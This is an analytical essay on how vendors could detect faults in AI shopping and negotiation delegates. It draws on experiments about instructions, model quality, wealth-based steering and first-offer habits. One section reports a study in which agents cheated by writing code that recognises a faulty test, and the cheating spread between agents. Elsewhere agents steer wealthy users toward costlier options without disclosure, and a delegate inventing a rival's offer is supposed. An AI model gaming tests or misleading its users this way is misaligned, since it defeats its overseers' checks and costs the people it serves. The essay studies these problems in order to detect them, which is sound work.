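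No public service yet appears to pool the results of one delegate's users and tell each of them whether theirs is out of line. The closest proposals concern monitoring and testing. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes that operators track how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs and rank failures by severity, but the results would stay with the operator. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is working with Stanford on *Loyal Agents*, a project that aims to keep AI agents acting in consumers' interests. Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, reports a call for such organisations to help develop standard tests of vendors' claims about their agents. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, offers a framework for evaluating agents' loyalty, but evaluating a model would not identify the one user whose copy had an outdated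 price guide.

Regulators may not have the data either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies largely on what companies report before they put a system on the market, and argues for continuing oversight of how agents behave in use.

An outside organisation could run the comparison without the vendor's full records. With 100 comparable purchases, the peer average would have a standard error of only $60, which would barely change a typical gap. The organisation could buy transaction data, as car-shopping websites have done. Fortune's *How TrueCar won auto dealers over* (2014) describes how such data let someone shopping for a Chevrolet Cruze in Houston see what hundreds of others had recently paid there. The data would also need to record which delegate, if any, made each purchase. A consumer group could instead ask users to send in their results, but people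 who suspect they overpaid may be more likely to reply, which would lower the peer average and make a bad deal look normal.

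## Why users of one model get different results

A large gap counts against a copy only if the user didn't cause it. Subtracting the peer average from a user's result removes the quality of the shared policy and the common shock, which leaves

gap_i = (u_i − ū) + (m_i − m̄) + (e_i − ē)

where a bar marks the average among the user's peers. The vendor is looking for the middle part, a fault in this copy. Luck, the last part, averages out over repeated deals, but the first part, the user's instructions and circumstances, may not, because the same person tends to give the same kind of instructions each time. A vendor that ignored it could waste its time repairing copies that had simply done what their users asked.

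The instructions explained most of the variation in results in one experiment and had no clear effect in another.

### Hundreds of instructions for one car

In the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues, each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent buying a Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The buyer and seller had $4,000 to divide, the difference between $18,000 and $22,000, and neither gained anything if they failed to agree. Participants earned a bonus of one-thousandth of their two agents' average share ($2 if each agent took half), so differences in taste or caution should not have affected the results.

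Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions. According to a summary of a January 2026 talk by Imas, the bad ones set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. Participants could also run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their instructions. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a web page by a company that sells simulated shoppers, adds that 299 people wrote instructions, that every agent ran on the same model, and that the buyer agents negotiated with the seller agents in a round robin. The agents were therefore copies of one delegate that differed only in their users' instructions.

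A round robin helps to separate each author's influence from luck. In this invented example, three buyers' agents each negotiate with three sellers' agents:

| | Seller X | Seller Y | Seller Z | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | $19,550 | $19,300 | $19,950 | $19,600 |
| Buyer B | $19,500 | $20,150 | $20,350 | $20,000 |
| Buyer C | $20,350 | $20,550 | $20,300 | $20,400 |
| Seller's average | $19,800 | $20,000 | $20,200 | $20,000 |

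Buyer A pays $400 less than the overall average, and seller X gets $200 less. If nothing else mattered, they would agree on $19,400. They agree on $19,550, and the extra $150 comes from chance or from how their two sets of instructions interact. Over the whole table, the buyers' and sellers' averages account for 75% of the variance. In a table this small, they would account for half of it by chance alone, but with 299 people on each side that figure would be less than 1%.

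Imas and colleagues traced about 73% of the variation in prices to the people who wrote the instructions. Their null hypothesis was that the model's randomness caused all of it, since even identical instructions lead to different prices. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63% of the variation. Measured characteristics of the participants, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained only 16.9%. The researchers use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue its user's goal effectively.

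eLLMo reports that prices varied more among agents using the same model than among another 304 people who haggled over the same car with each other directly. The variance was 16.5% higher, which makes the standard deviation about 8% larger. One likely reason is that people split the $4,000 evenly in about 35% of their deals, compared with 14% for the agents. Women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but their selling agents did better than men's, although the agents were not told who had written their instructions.

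The 73% includes the effects of both buyers' and sellers' instructions, so only part of it comes from a user's own instructions. If buyers and sellers contributed equally, each side's instructions would account for about 36% of the variance. In the earlier example, car buyers' results had a standard deviation of $600, so a buyer's own instructions would contribute a standard deviation of about $360. That is much more than the $200 assumed there for all lasting differences between users. A fault that cost $300 per deal would then be smaller than the ordinary difference between two people's instructions, and no number of deals would be enough to distinguish the two.

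### The same belongings in four markets

In Project Deal, which ran in December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Software turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in the messaging program Slack without consulting anyone.

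Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people and belongings. Opus represented everyone in two runs, and in the other two each participant got Opus or Haiku at random. Participants later exchanged the goods traded in one all-Opus run, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Comparing average prices would be misleading, because one agent might happen to sell a snowboard and another a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic therefore used item fixed effects, which give every item its own baseline price in a regression. The regression learns about the models only from differences between sales of the same item. It also gives each run a baseline, in case prices were generally higher in one of them. With the estimates from all 782 sales, the equation is

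price = item's baseline + run's baseline + $2.68 if Opus sells − $2.45 if Opus buys + noise

If an item would go for $12 between two Haiku agents, it should go for $14.68 when Opus sells to Haiku, $9.55 when Haiku sells to Opus and $12.23 between two Opus agents. Opus's effects on the price as seller and as buyer were both statistically significant, but they almost cancelled out when Opus was on both sides. A user's result therefore depended on the other person's model as well as their own.

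Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. In the regression, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that. Much of the rest probably reflects what the two groups bought, which the item baselines adjust for. Anthropic cautions that the regression covers only completed sales and that agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, the estimates overstate how much better it haggled.

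Users' opinions would not have revealed any of this, since they rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so the dollar figures may not hold for current ones.

To study the instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. About 41% had, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who analysed the experiment's technical appendix. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers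 paid $0.56 more than other buyers, a difference that was also not significant.

### Why the experiments disagree about instructions

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues. The results also differ in that better models mattered little in the car experiment, while in Project Deal the model mattered much more than the instructions.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counted as instructions. Imas and colleagues measured the effect of everything a person wrote, including any opening offer or plan for making concessions. Anthropic's test reduced each interview to a yes or no about aggression. Telling an agent to be tough may have little effect even if telling it what opening offer to make has a large one. The asking price is also an instruction, and sellers who set a higher one got more money. Those sellers may have owned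 more valuable things, in which case Anthropic was right to adjust for the asking price. But if they asked for more because they were aggressive, the adjustment removed part of the effect the test was supposed to measure.

Project Deal was also much better at detecting differences between models than between instructions. The same item could have an Opus seller in one run and a Haiku seller in another, but its owner's instructions were the same in all four runs, so Anthropic could judge the instructions only by comparing different people. The published estimate and its p-value of 0.778 imply a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 saved to $4.50 lost per item for buyers who gave aggressive instructions. The data therefore can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers more than the $2.45 they saved by having Opus.

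Other experiments also give mixed answers about how much a user's wording matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote instructions for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. By contrast, *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent held some money and another asked for it, and rewriting the asker's appeal left the outcomes equivalent. Which agent held the money explained about half the variance in how much changed hands, while which agent asked explained about 2%. But every holder had instructions to keep as much as possible, so holders were probably harder to persuade than a dealer who wants to sell a car.

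A car purchase through a delegate resembles both main experiments in some ways. The buyer and dealer may have thousands of dollars to divide, as in the Camry experiment, whereas Project Deal's mostly cheap items left little to haggle over. But few customers will write a strategic playbook and test it repeatedly. If most type three similar lines, their instructions will explain less of the variation in results than 299 carefully written playbooks did. The summary of Imas's talk also suggests that the differences may shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because the agents will then respond more to a user's main goals and less to the phrasing.

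A vendor can measure how much a user's instructions matter by replaying them. Suppose one user saved $900 less than the peer average. The vendor could give that user's instructions to 20 fresh copies and a typical user's instructions to 20 others, and have all of them negotiate with the same simulated dealers. If luck has a standard deviation of $600, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about $190. A difference near $900 would mean the instructions explain the gap, while one near zero would point to bad luck, the user's local dealers or a fault in the original copy. The test works only if the simulated dealers respond to instructions roughly as real ones do.

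Even if the instructions explain the gap, the user is not necessarily to blame. All the participants in the Camry experiment wanted as much money as possible, and some got much less because of how they wrote their instructions. The better writers deserve some credit for their results, but a model that understood what its users wanted would depend less on their phrasing. The $900 gap can therefore be partly due to the user's contribution and partly due to a weakness of the policy.

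### Adjusting for the user's circumstances

Replaying thousands of purchases would be expensive, so a vendor would probably adjust the results statistically for users' traits, much as Shleifer's regression allows for differences between towns. If buyers with only one dealer nearby save $300 less on average, a user in that position whose gap is −$500 has an adjusted gap of −$200. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer and reduces the spread, so a faulty copy is easier to find.

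The adjustment works well for a shortage of dealers, which raises car prices no matter who negotiates. It is dangerous when a trait affects the result through the delegate's own behaviour. Shleifer's regression should leave out anything the company can change, but that safeguard is not enough here, because a delegate can spend more freely for a rich user even though it can't change how rich the user is.

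Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested for this behaviour in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these had two possible values, and the users covered every combination. Each wealthy Alex therefore had a counterpart in financial trouble who was otherwise identical.

An agent searched a list of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, and recommended five options. The options and prices were the same for everyone, and the researchers recorded the average price of the five recommendations. Users made one of four kinds of request: a neutral one, one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality, or one with a fixed limit such as "under $200". The researchers also varied what the agent could learn about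 the user in 14 ways, from nothing to a full profile or an inbox of ten emails. With 13 models, this came to about 325,000 trials.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users in every category with reliable data. When the agents could look up the whole profile, the average differences between wealthy and poor users included:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
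|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

These differences are not necessarily faults. A richer traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat, and the researchers accept that they can't tell whether such recommendations make people worse off. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test because the user has said what matters to them. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a difference of $208. The difference was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. So the model with the largest overall effect mostly followed requests for the cheapest flight. A fixed price limit brought the difference close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

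The agents rarely told users that they had weighed cost against anything else. They could work out who was rich without a profile, from clues in the emails such as a tax filing with large capital gains. Agents often steered more when they could read only two emails than when they could read all ten. For Opus 4.8, the difference in flight prices was $248 after two emails and $59 after the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern, and in 97% of its two-email trials it read the two financial messages first. Two equally rich users of one model could get different recommendations because one had connected more of their email.

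All the users were synthetic, each made a single request, and wealth had only two levels. These simplifications may have given the agents a clearer signal than real inboxes would.

### How adjustment can hide a fault

Suppose a vendor's delegate behaves like Gemini 2.5 Flash and half of its users are wealthy. All of them ask for the cheapest flight.

| Users | Average fare | Compared with all users | Compared with users of similar wealth |
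|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | $336 | $104 more | no difference |
| Poor | $128 | $104 less | no difference |

The comparison with all users shows that the wealthy ones are paying too much. A vendor that adjusts for wealth will miss this, because it compares overcharged users only with each other. The regression predicts that wealthy people pay $208 more, and the adjustment removes this difference as if it came from the users, although the delegate causes it.

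Leaving wealth out of the regression does not fully solve the problem, because other traits can stand in for it. Suppose the vendor adjusts for neighbourhood, and 80% of wealthy users live in expensive neighbourhoods while 80% of poor users live in cheap ones. The average fare is about $294 in the expensive neighbourhoods and $170 in the cheap ones. After the adjustment, wealthy users appear to overpay by an average of $67 instead of $104, so the adjustment hides more than a third of the overpayment.

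The user's budget raises the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues saw agents with generous budgets settle early. If a vendor compared only users with similar budgets, it would treat this early settling as normal.

Adjustment is still useful for finding one faulty copy among many sound ones. If a wealthy user's delegate has an outdated price guide, comparing it with other wealthy users' delegates removes a difference unrelated to the guide. The vendor should therefore calculate results with and without the adjustment, and examine the size of each adjustment before subtracting it. An adjustment of $208 for wealth, among people who all asked for the cheapest flight, is evidence of a fault in the policy.

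The adjustment is harder for the vendor to interpret when users have not said what they want. Suppose wealthy users of a travel delegate spend $200 more on flights after a neutral request. If they had booked for themselves, they might have spent $120 more, in which case the delegate added $80, or they might have spent no more, in which case it added the whole $200. The results are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can tell the cases apart. The vendor can learn more from a test like that of Priyanshu and colleagues, which keeps the request and the options the same and changes only the financial information. The vendor could rerun past requests without that information and then ask users which recommendation they prefer.

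Hiding the user's finances from the delegate has a very different effect from adjusting for them afterwards. When the researchers blocked the financial part of the profile, the difference in flight prices fell to $17 or less for every model. Blocking other information usually left the difference in place and sometimes increased it. With GPT-5.5, for example, hiding the user's employment raised the difference in insurance premiums from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details it still had.

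## Why a flaw in every copy does not show

Adjusting for wealth can hide a fault that affects only wealthy users. A shared flaw, one in the policy itself and so in every copy, stays hidden even without that adjustment, because subtracting the peer average removes the policy's quality, q, along with the common shock, c. If a flaw lowers q by $500, each user saves $500 less and the average also falls by $500, so each user's gap from the average stays the same.

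Suppose that a sound delegate saves its users $1,000 on average in an ordinary market. This month the average saving is only $500. Perhaps car prices rose by $500 and the delegate is sound. Or perhaps prices held steady and every copy overpaid by $500. These are the results of four of the 10,000 users in each case:

| User | Circumstances and luck | Saving if prices rose | Saving if every copy overpays | Gap in both cases |
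|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$300 | $1,000 − $500 + $300 = $800 | $500 + $0 + $300 = $800 | +$300 |
| B | −$100 | $1,000 − $500 − $100 = $400 | $500 + $0 − $100 = $400 | −$100 |
| C | −$400 | $1,000 − $500 − $400 = $100 | $500 + $0 − $400 = $100 | −$400 |
| D | +$200 | $1,000 − $500 + $200 = $700 | $500 + $0 + $200 = $700 | +$200 |

The two cases produce the same data, to the dollar, but in the first the users should keep their delegate, and in the second it has cost them a total of $5 million.

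### More users do not help

Ten thousand results measure the sum q + c very well. If circumstances and luck have a standard deviation of $600, the average is accurate to about $6, and with a million users it would be accurate to about 60 cents. But no number of users can split the sum into its parts. Take any quality q, any market c and any amount d. A delegate of quality q − d in a market of c + d gives user i

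(q − d) + (c + d) + u_i + m_i + e_i = q + c + u_i + m_i + e_i

which is the same result as before. Every possible set of results is therefore equally probable in both worlds, whatever the number of users. A statistical test that raises the alarm 90% of the time when the delegate has the flaw will also raise it 90% of the time when the delegate is sound and the market is to blame.

Waiting doesn't help either. The market changes from month to month, but adding d to every month's c and subtracting it from q still leaves all the results unchanged. If savings dropped on the day of a software update, the vendor would have good reason to suspect the update, but a flaw that has been there since launch causes no such drop.

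Suppose that before looking at any results, the vendor believes c has a standard deviation of $200 and q has one of $300. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess divides the $500 shortfall in proportion to their variances, attributing about $346 to the delegate (q) and $154 to the market (c). The vendor's uncertainty about q falls from $300 to about $166, and more users cannot reduce it further. Because this estimate of q depends on what the vendor already believed about c, better information about q has to come from outside the comparison.

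### Why the average works better for people

Human negotiators differ, so negotiator i has quality μ + a_i, where μ is ordinary competence and a_i is that person's own strength or weakness. If the a_i are independent and have a standard deviation of $300, their average across 100 peers will be within about $30 of zero. The peer average is then close to μ + c, which is what an ordinary negotiator would have saved in that month's market. Someone who is $800 worse than ordinary will have a gap of about −$800, apart from luck.

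People's faults only partly average out, since colleagues may have learned the same bad habit from the same manual. Let ρ be the share of the variance in quality that comes from something common to the whole group. With 100 peers, the errors are:

| Share in common, ρ | Typical error in the peer average | Typical difference in quality that the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30 | $301 |
| 20% | $137 | $270 |
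| 50% | $213 | $213 |
| 80% | $269 | $135 |
| 100% | $300 | $0 |

Copies of one model are in the last row. Their average is no closer to ordinary competence than a single copy is.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that if firms deploy copies of the same agent, its mistakes will be correlated and will not cancel out. They are concerned with the fragility of the economy, and suggest that trading algorithms probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The same correlation also keeps people from finding the mistakes by comparing one copy with another.

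The theory of algorithmic monoculture studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one system. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021, showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy but independent judgements would. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give the example of someone who applies to several banks for a loan. If each bank has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the applicant, three banks that decide independently will all do so 0.1% of the time, but three that use the same model will all do so 10% of the time. Likewise, a car buyer who asks two more copies of the same AI to check a deal doesn't get two independent opinions.

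Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several models that seldom fail together. The answer depends on why a model fails. If chance in the training process caused the failure, training again on the same data may avoid it. But if the data contain no examples of people like the applicant, every model trained on them may fail, and the remedy is more data. In the worst case, the amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint failure rate the developer will accept. Copies have the same weights, so they share failures of both kinds.

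The rejected applicant at least knows that every bank refused, but the overcharged car buyer sees a price close to what everybody else paid. Each user has reason to pick the delegate with the best reputation, but if they all do, the resulting monoculture leaves no users of other delegates whose results could reveal its faults by comparison.

### Which flaws leave a trace

A defect in the policy is present in every copy, but it may affect only some purchases. Here are three invented flaws among 10,000 users:

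| Flaw | Users affected | Loss for each | Total loss | Gap of affected users | Gap of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes too early in every negotiation | 10,000 | $500 | $5,000,000 | $0 | none left |
| Concedes too early to private sellers | 2,000 | $800 | $1,600,000 | −$640 | +$160 |
| Misreads a rare clause about fees | 5 | $3,000 | $15,000 | −$2,999 | +$2 |

The flaw that does the most damage leaves no gap at all, while the one that costs least in total produces the largest gaps.

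The private-seller flaw shows up when the vendor compares users who bought privately with users who bought from dealers, but not when it compares private buyers only with each other. The overspending on wealthy users' flights was hidden in the same way. Even the difference between private and dealer buyers is ambiguous, because private sellers might simply be harder to bargain with. The vendor again observes only the sum of how well the policy deals with private sellers and the state of the private market.

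Misreading the fee clause looks like bad luck. Five users have results five standard deviations below the average, and a vendor that investigates will find no stale price guide and no tampering. If it then has the same copy make another purchase, the clause probably won't come up, the result will be normal, and the vendor may conclude that the first was a fluke. All 10,000 copies would have misread the clause, but 9,995 never encountered it. The vendor could discover this by sending the dealer's exact messages to 20 fresh copies. If nearly all of them make the same mistake, the fault is in the shared policy, not in one user's copy.

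### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found a habit of this kind in a simulated market. AI agents bought restaurant meals and building work for invented customers from other AI agents that represented businesses. The buying agent could search for businesses, ask questions, receive priced proposals and pay for one. Its instructions were to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

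In one test, the researchers recorded whether agents bought from the first, second or third business to send a proposal. An agent with no preference for early offers would choose each a third of the time. A summary on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page gives these shares:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
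| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Among the models that could complete purchases, Bansal and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 took the first offer least often. Even so, when hiring contractors it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. All of these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may rest on only about 15 purchases, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show a strong preference for the first offer. The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, so their choices depended mainly on which business replied first.

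Accepting the first offer costs more when offers vary more. Suppose dealers' quotes for one car follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $600. The lowest of three quotes averages about $508 below the mean, so a delegate that takes the first quote pays about $508 more on average than one that takes the lowest of three. If every copy takes the first quote, the average gap is still zero. The standard deviation of the prices paid rises from about $449 to $600, but a vendor that has only seen the larger figure will take it for the natural spread of the market. If the vendor investigates the users with the worst gaps, it will find that their copies accepted the first offer. But it will find the same in nearly all the other records, and may decide that this is how the delegate works.

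No later study appears to have repeated the timing test on newer models, but several have tested related habits. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), buyer agents haggled over a product with a seller whose opening price was always above the buyer's maximum. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always closed a deal, but, like the older GPT-4.1, they gave away nearly all of the money available to divide. Explicitly telling the models to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model gained more.

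*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested whether agents stop searching too soon. In its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the best of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. It succeeded in 90% of runs on a neutral website. When the site promoted other products, it failed in all 50 runs, stopping on the first page each time. If fifty users had each had one of these copies, comparing them would have given no user a reason to suspect their own, because all the copies stopped at the same point.

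This habit can change, however. On the easier shopping tasks in CAVEAT, with promotion switched on and little time to reason, GPT-5 bought the best product 0% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, Sol reached 90%. On the hardest tasks, software that made Sol check its decision before buying raised its success rate from zero to 80%. Training can also help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent fixed on one early bidder who could pay up to $25.40 and never learned that another could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent treated the opening bids as uninformative and kept probing.

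*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested the effect of list order rather than the timing of offers. Of 28 models that chose between hotels, five small ones took the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 chose based on the hotels' attributes, but weighed them very differently. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A user who compared one copy of Phi-4 Mini only with other copies would think $393 was normal. Some users might want those rooms, since the model gives more weight to quality, but the comparison would not show them that another model would book cheaper ones.

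### When copies bargain with copies

If sellers use the same delegate as buyers, the flaw can vanish from the prices themselves. Return to the car that the seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000. Suppose two sound agents would agree on $20,000, and that a flawed agent concedes $600 too much on whichever side it works:

| | Sound seller | Flawed seller |
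|---|---|---|
| Sound buyer | $20,000 | $19,400 |
| Flawed buyer | $20,600 | $20,000 |

Two flawed copies reach the same price as two sound agents. Even someone who knew that $20,000 was the fair price would not notice the flaw until the delegate met a different counterparty and paid $20,600. Project Deal gives some support for this. The regression described earlier implies almost the same price between two Haiku agents as between two Opus agents, although Haiku did worse when it faced Opus. Anthropic never ran a market with Haiku alone, so this is a prediction. Flawed copies may also complete fewer deals. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. If two weak agents often fail to agree, their users lose the $4,000 they could have divided each time, and an average of completed sales leaves that loss out.

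The weaknesses also cancel only if they are symmetrical. An agent that gives way to whoever names a figure first will do badly as a buyer if sellers always open, and well as a seller. Microsoft Research's test included one such pairing, with Gemini 3 Flash buying from Gemini 3 Flash. The seller made the first offer, and the buyer got almost nothing even though it had the higher reasoning setting. In the car example, that would mean a price near $22,000. A vendor that averaged buyers' and sellers' results together would not see this, because the two sides' shares of each deal always add up to $4,000, so the average user gets $2,000 however badly the buyers do.

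### When prices absorb the weakness

Counterparties can learn a delegate's habits. A dealer who notices that it usually accepts the first quote can add $500 to that quote. A tactic that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas working out how to exploit one human buyer is seldom worth much, because the next buyer has different habits.

Several experiments show how much sellers can gain. Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, and it went from 0 purchases in 60 runs to 48. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that when two software tools had identical descriptions, being listed first raised a tool's share of the choices by about 72 percentage points, though Claude tended to prefer the second. Kireyev found models that hardly react to a hotel's price until it reaches about $200, so a hotel that charges less could raise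 its rate to just below that level and lose few of the models' bookings.

Once dealers raise their quotes, the market price starts to include the overpayment. Suppose a share of all car buyers use the delegate and overpay by $500 each, while everyone else pays the old price. If 10% use it, the average price rises by $50, and against that average the delegate's users appear to overpay by $450. If half use it, they appear to overpay by $250, and if 90% do, by only $50. If dealers can't tell who is using a delegate and quote everyone the higher price, then prices really have risen by $500. In that case the flaw in q has caused the change in c, and the two worlds from the start of the section are the same.

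According to Hadfield and Koh, AI buyers' mistakes would leave prices sound if each consumer had little effect on prices and the mistakes were independent of each other and averaged zero. When every copy shares a habit, the mistakes are not independent, and if the habit always favours the seller, they don't average zero either. But Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which distorted AI choices lower market prices, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. The sellers in Bansal and colleagues' market did not learn from past sales, so that experiment cannot show whether shared mistakes would raise or lower prices. The researchers do expect businesses to invest in faster replies instead of better offers if speed wins the sale.

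### When cheating becomes normal

A fault can also start in a few copies and spread until it is the norm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the bad test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade.

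When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any marks. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round, and 64 were told to stay honest. Over four rounds, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

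Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Cheating in the networks was 12% with them and 30% without them. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

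A delegate's equivalent of this cheat might be to invent a rival dealer's offer. Suppose this saves $500. If 1% of copies do it, each cheating copy has a gap of +$495 and stands out. If 94% do it, a cheating copy's gap is only +$30 and an honest copy's is −$470, so a vendor that investigated the worst results would be investigating the honest copies. Vaid's agents were in a similar position, because honest code failed the faulty test and a ranking by test results would have put the cheats on top.

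Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to haggling. The cheating also stopped when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Copies can only imitate what they see, and delegates that work separately for their users have no shared record from which to learn a trick. A vendor would create one if it let its copies share notes on which tactics worked with which dealers.

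## What standards from outside the copies can reveal

To find a flaw that every copy shares, a vendor needs an outside standard, a measure of good results that does not come from copies of the same model. The vendor could compare its delegate with a rival's, with another version of its own, with human negotiators or with the best possible deal. Rivals, other versions and people may each share part of the flaw, and that part cancels out of the comparison, as it does among copies.

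### Another vendor's model

Suppose two vendors' delegates buy similar cars in the same month. Let Q be what a sound delegate would save in an ordinary market, and c the common shock. Vendor A's delegate has a flaw that costs s + a per purchase, and vendor B's has one that costs s + b, where s is the part they share. Over enough randomly assigned purchases, luck and circumstances average out, and the mean savings are

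A = Q + c − (s + a)

B = Q + c − (s + b)

B − A = a − b

Comparing the two delegates cancels out the effect of the market, but it also cancels out s. Suppose A's delegate always takes the first quote, as GPT-4o did in the market that Bansal and colleagues built. B's delegate takes the first quote 60% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did when it hired contractors, and otherwise takes the lowest of three. With the spread of quotes assumed earlier, these habits cost users $508 and $305 per car. The comparison shows that A's users lose $203 more per car than B's, but not that B's users lose $305 themselves.

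If B's delegate can't do better than a sound one, the comparison implies that A's flaw costs at least $203. Adding a third vendor would raise that minimum only if its delegate beat B's.

Models from different vendors can differ a great deal. Kireyev estimated that, at a reference price of $250 a night, models would pay between $68 and $1,071 extra for a hotel with one more point on a ten-point review scale. But 11 of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' attributes preferred all five major chains to a comparable independent hotel, partly because of the chains' locations. A traveller who compared two of those 11 might not notice the preference.

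The test is fairly cheap for an organisation with many buyers. With 1,000 purchases per vendor and a standard deviation of $600 per purchase, the difference between the two vendors' averages has a standard error of about $27. The test would cost $40,000 per vendor at CarEdge's $40 fee, assuming the buyers wanted cars anyway. A single user who tries each delegate once learns little, because the difference between two purchases has a standard deviation of about $850 from luck alone.

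### How often different models fail together

How much a rival can reveal depends on the size of s. The best measurements of s come from exam questions, forecasts and computer programs, where researchers know the right answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. They measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since good models agree on most right answers. In the larger group, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, where each question had fewer options, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as vendors improve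 their models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Two models tend to give the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 means the maximum possible.

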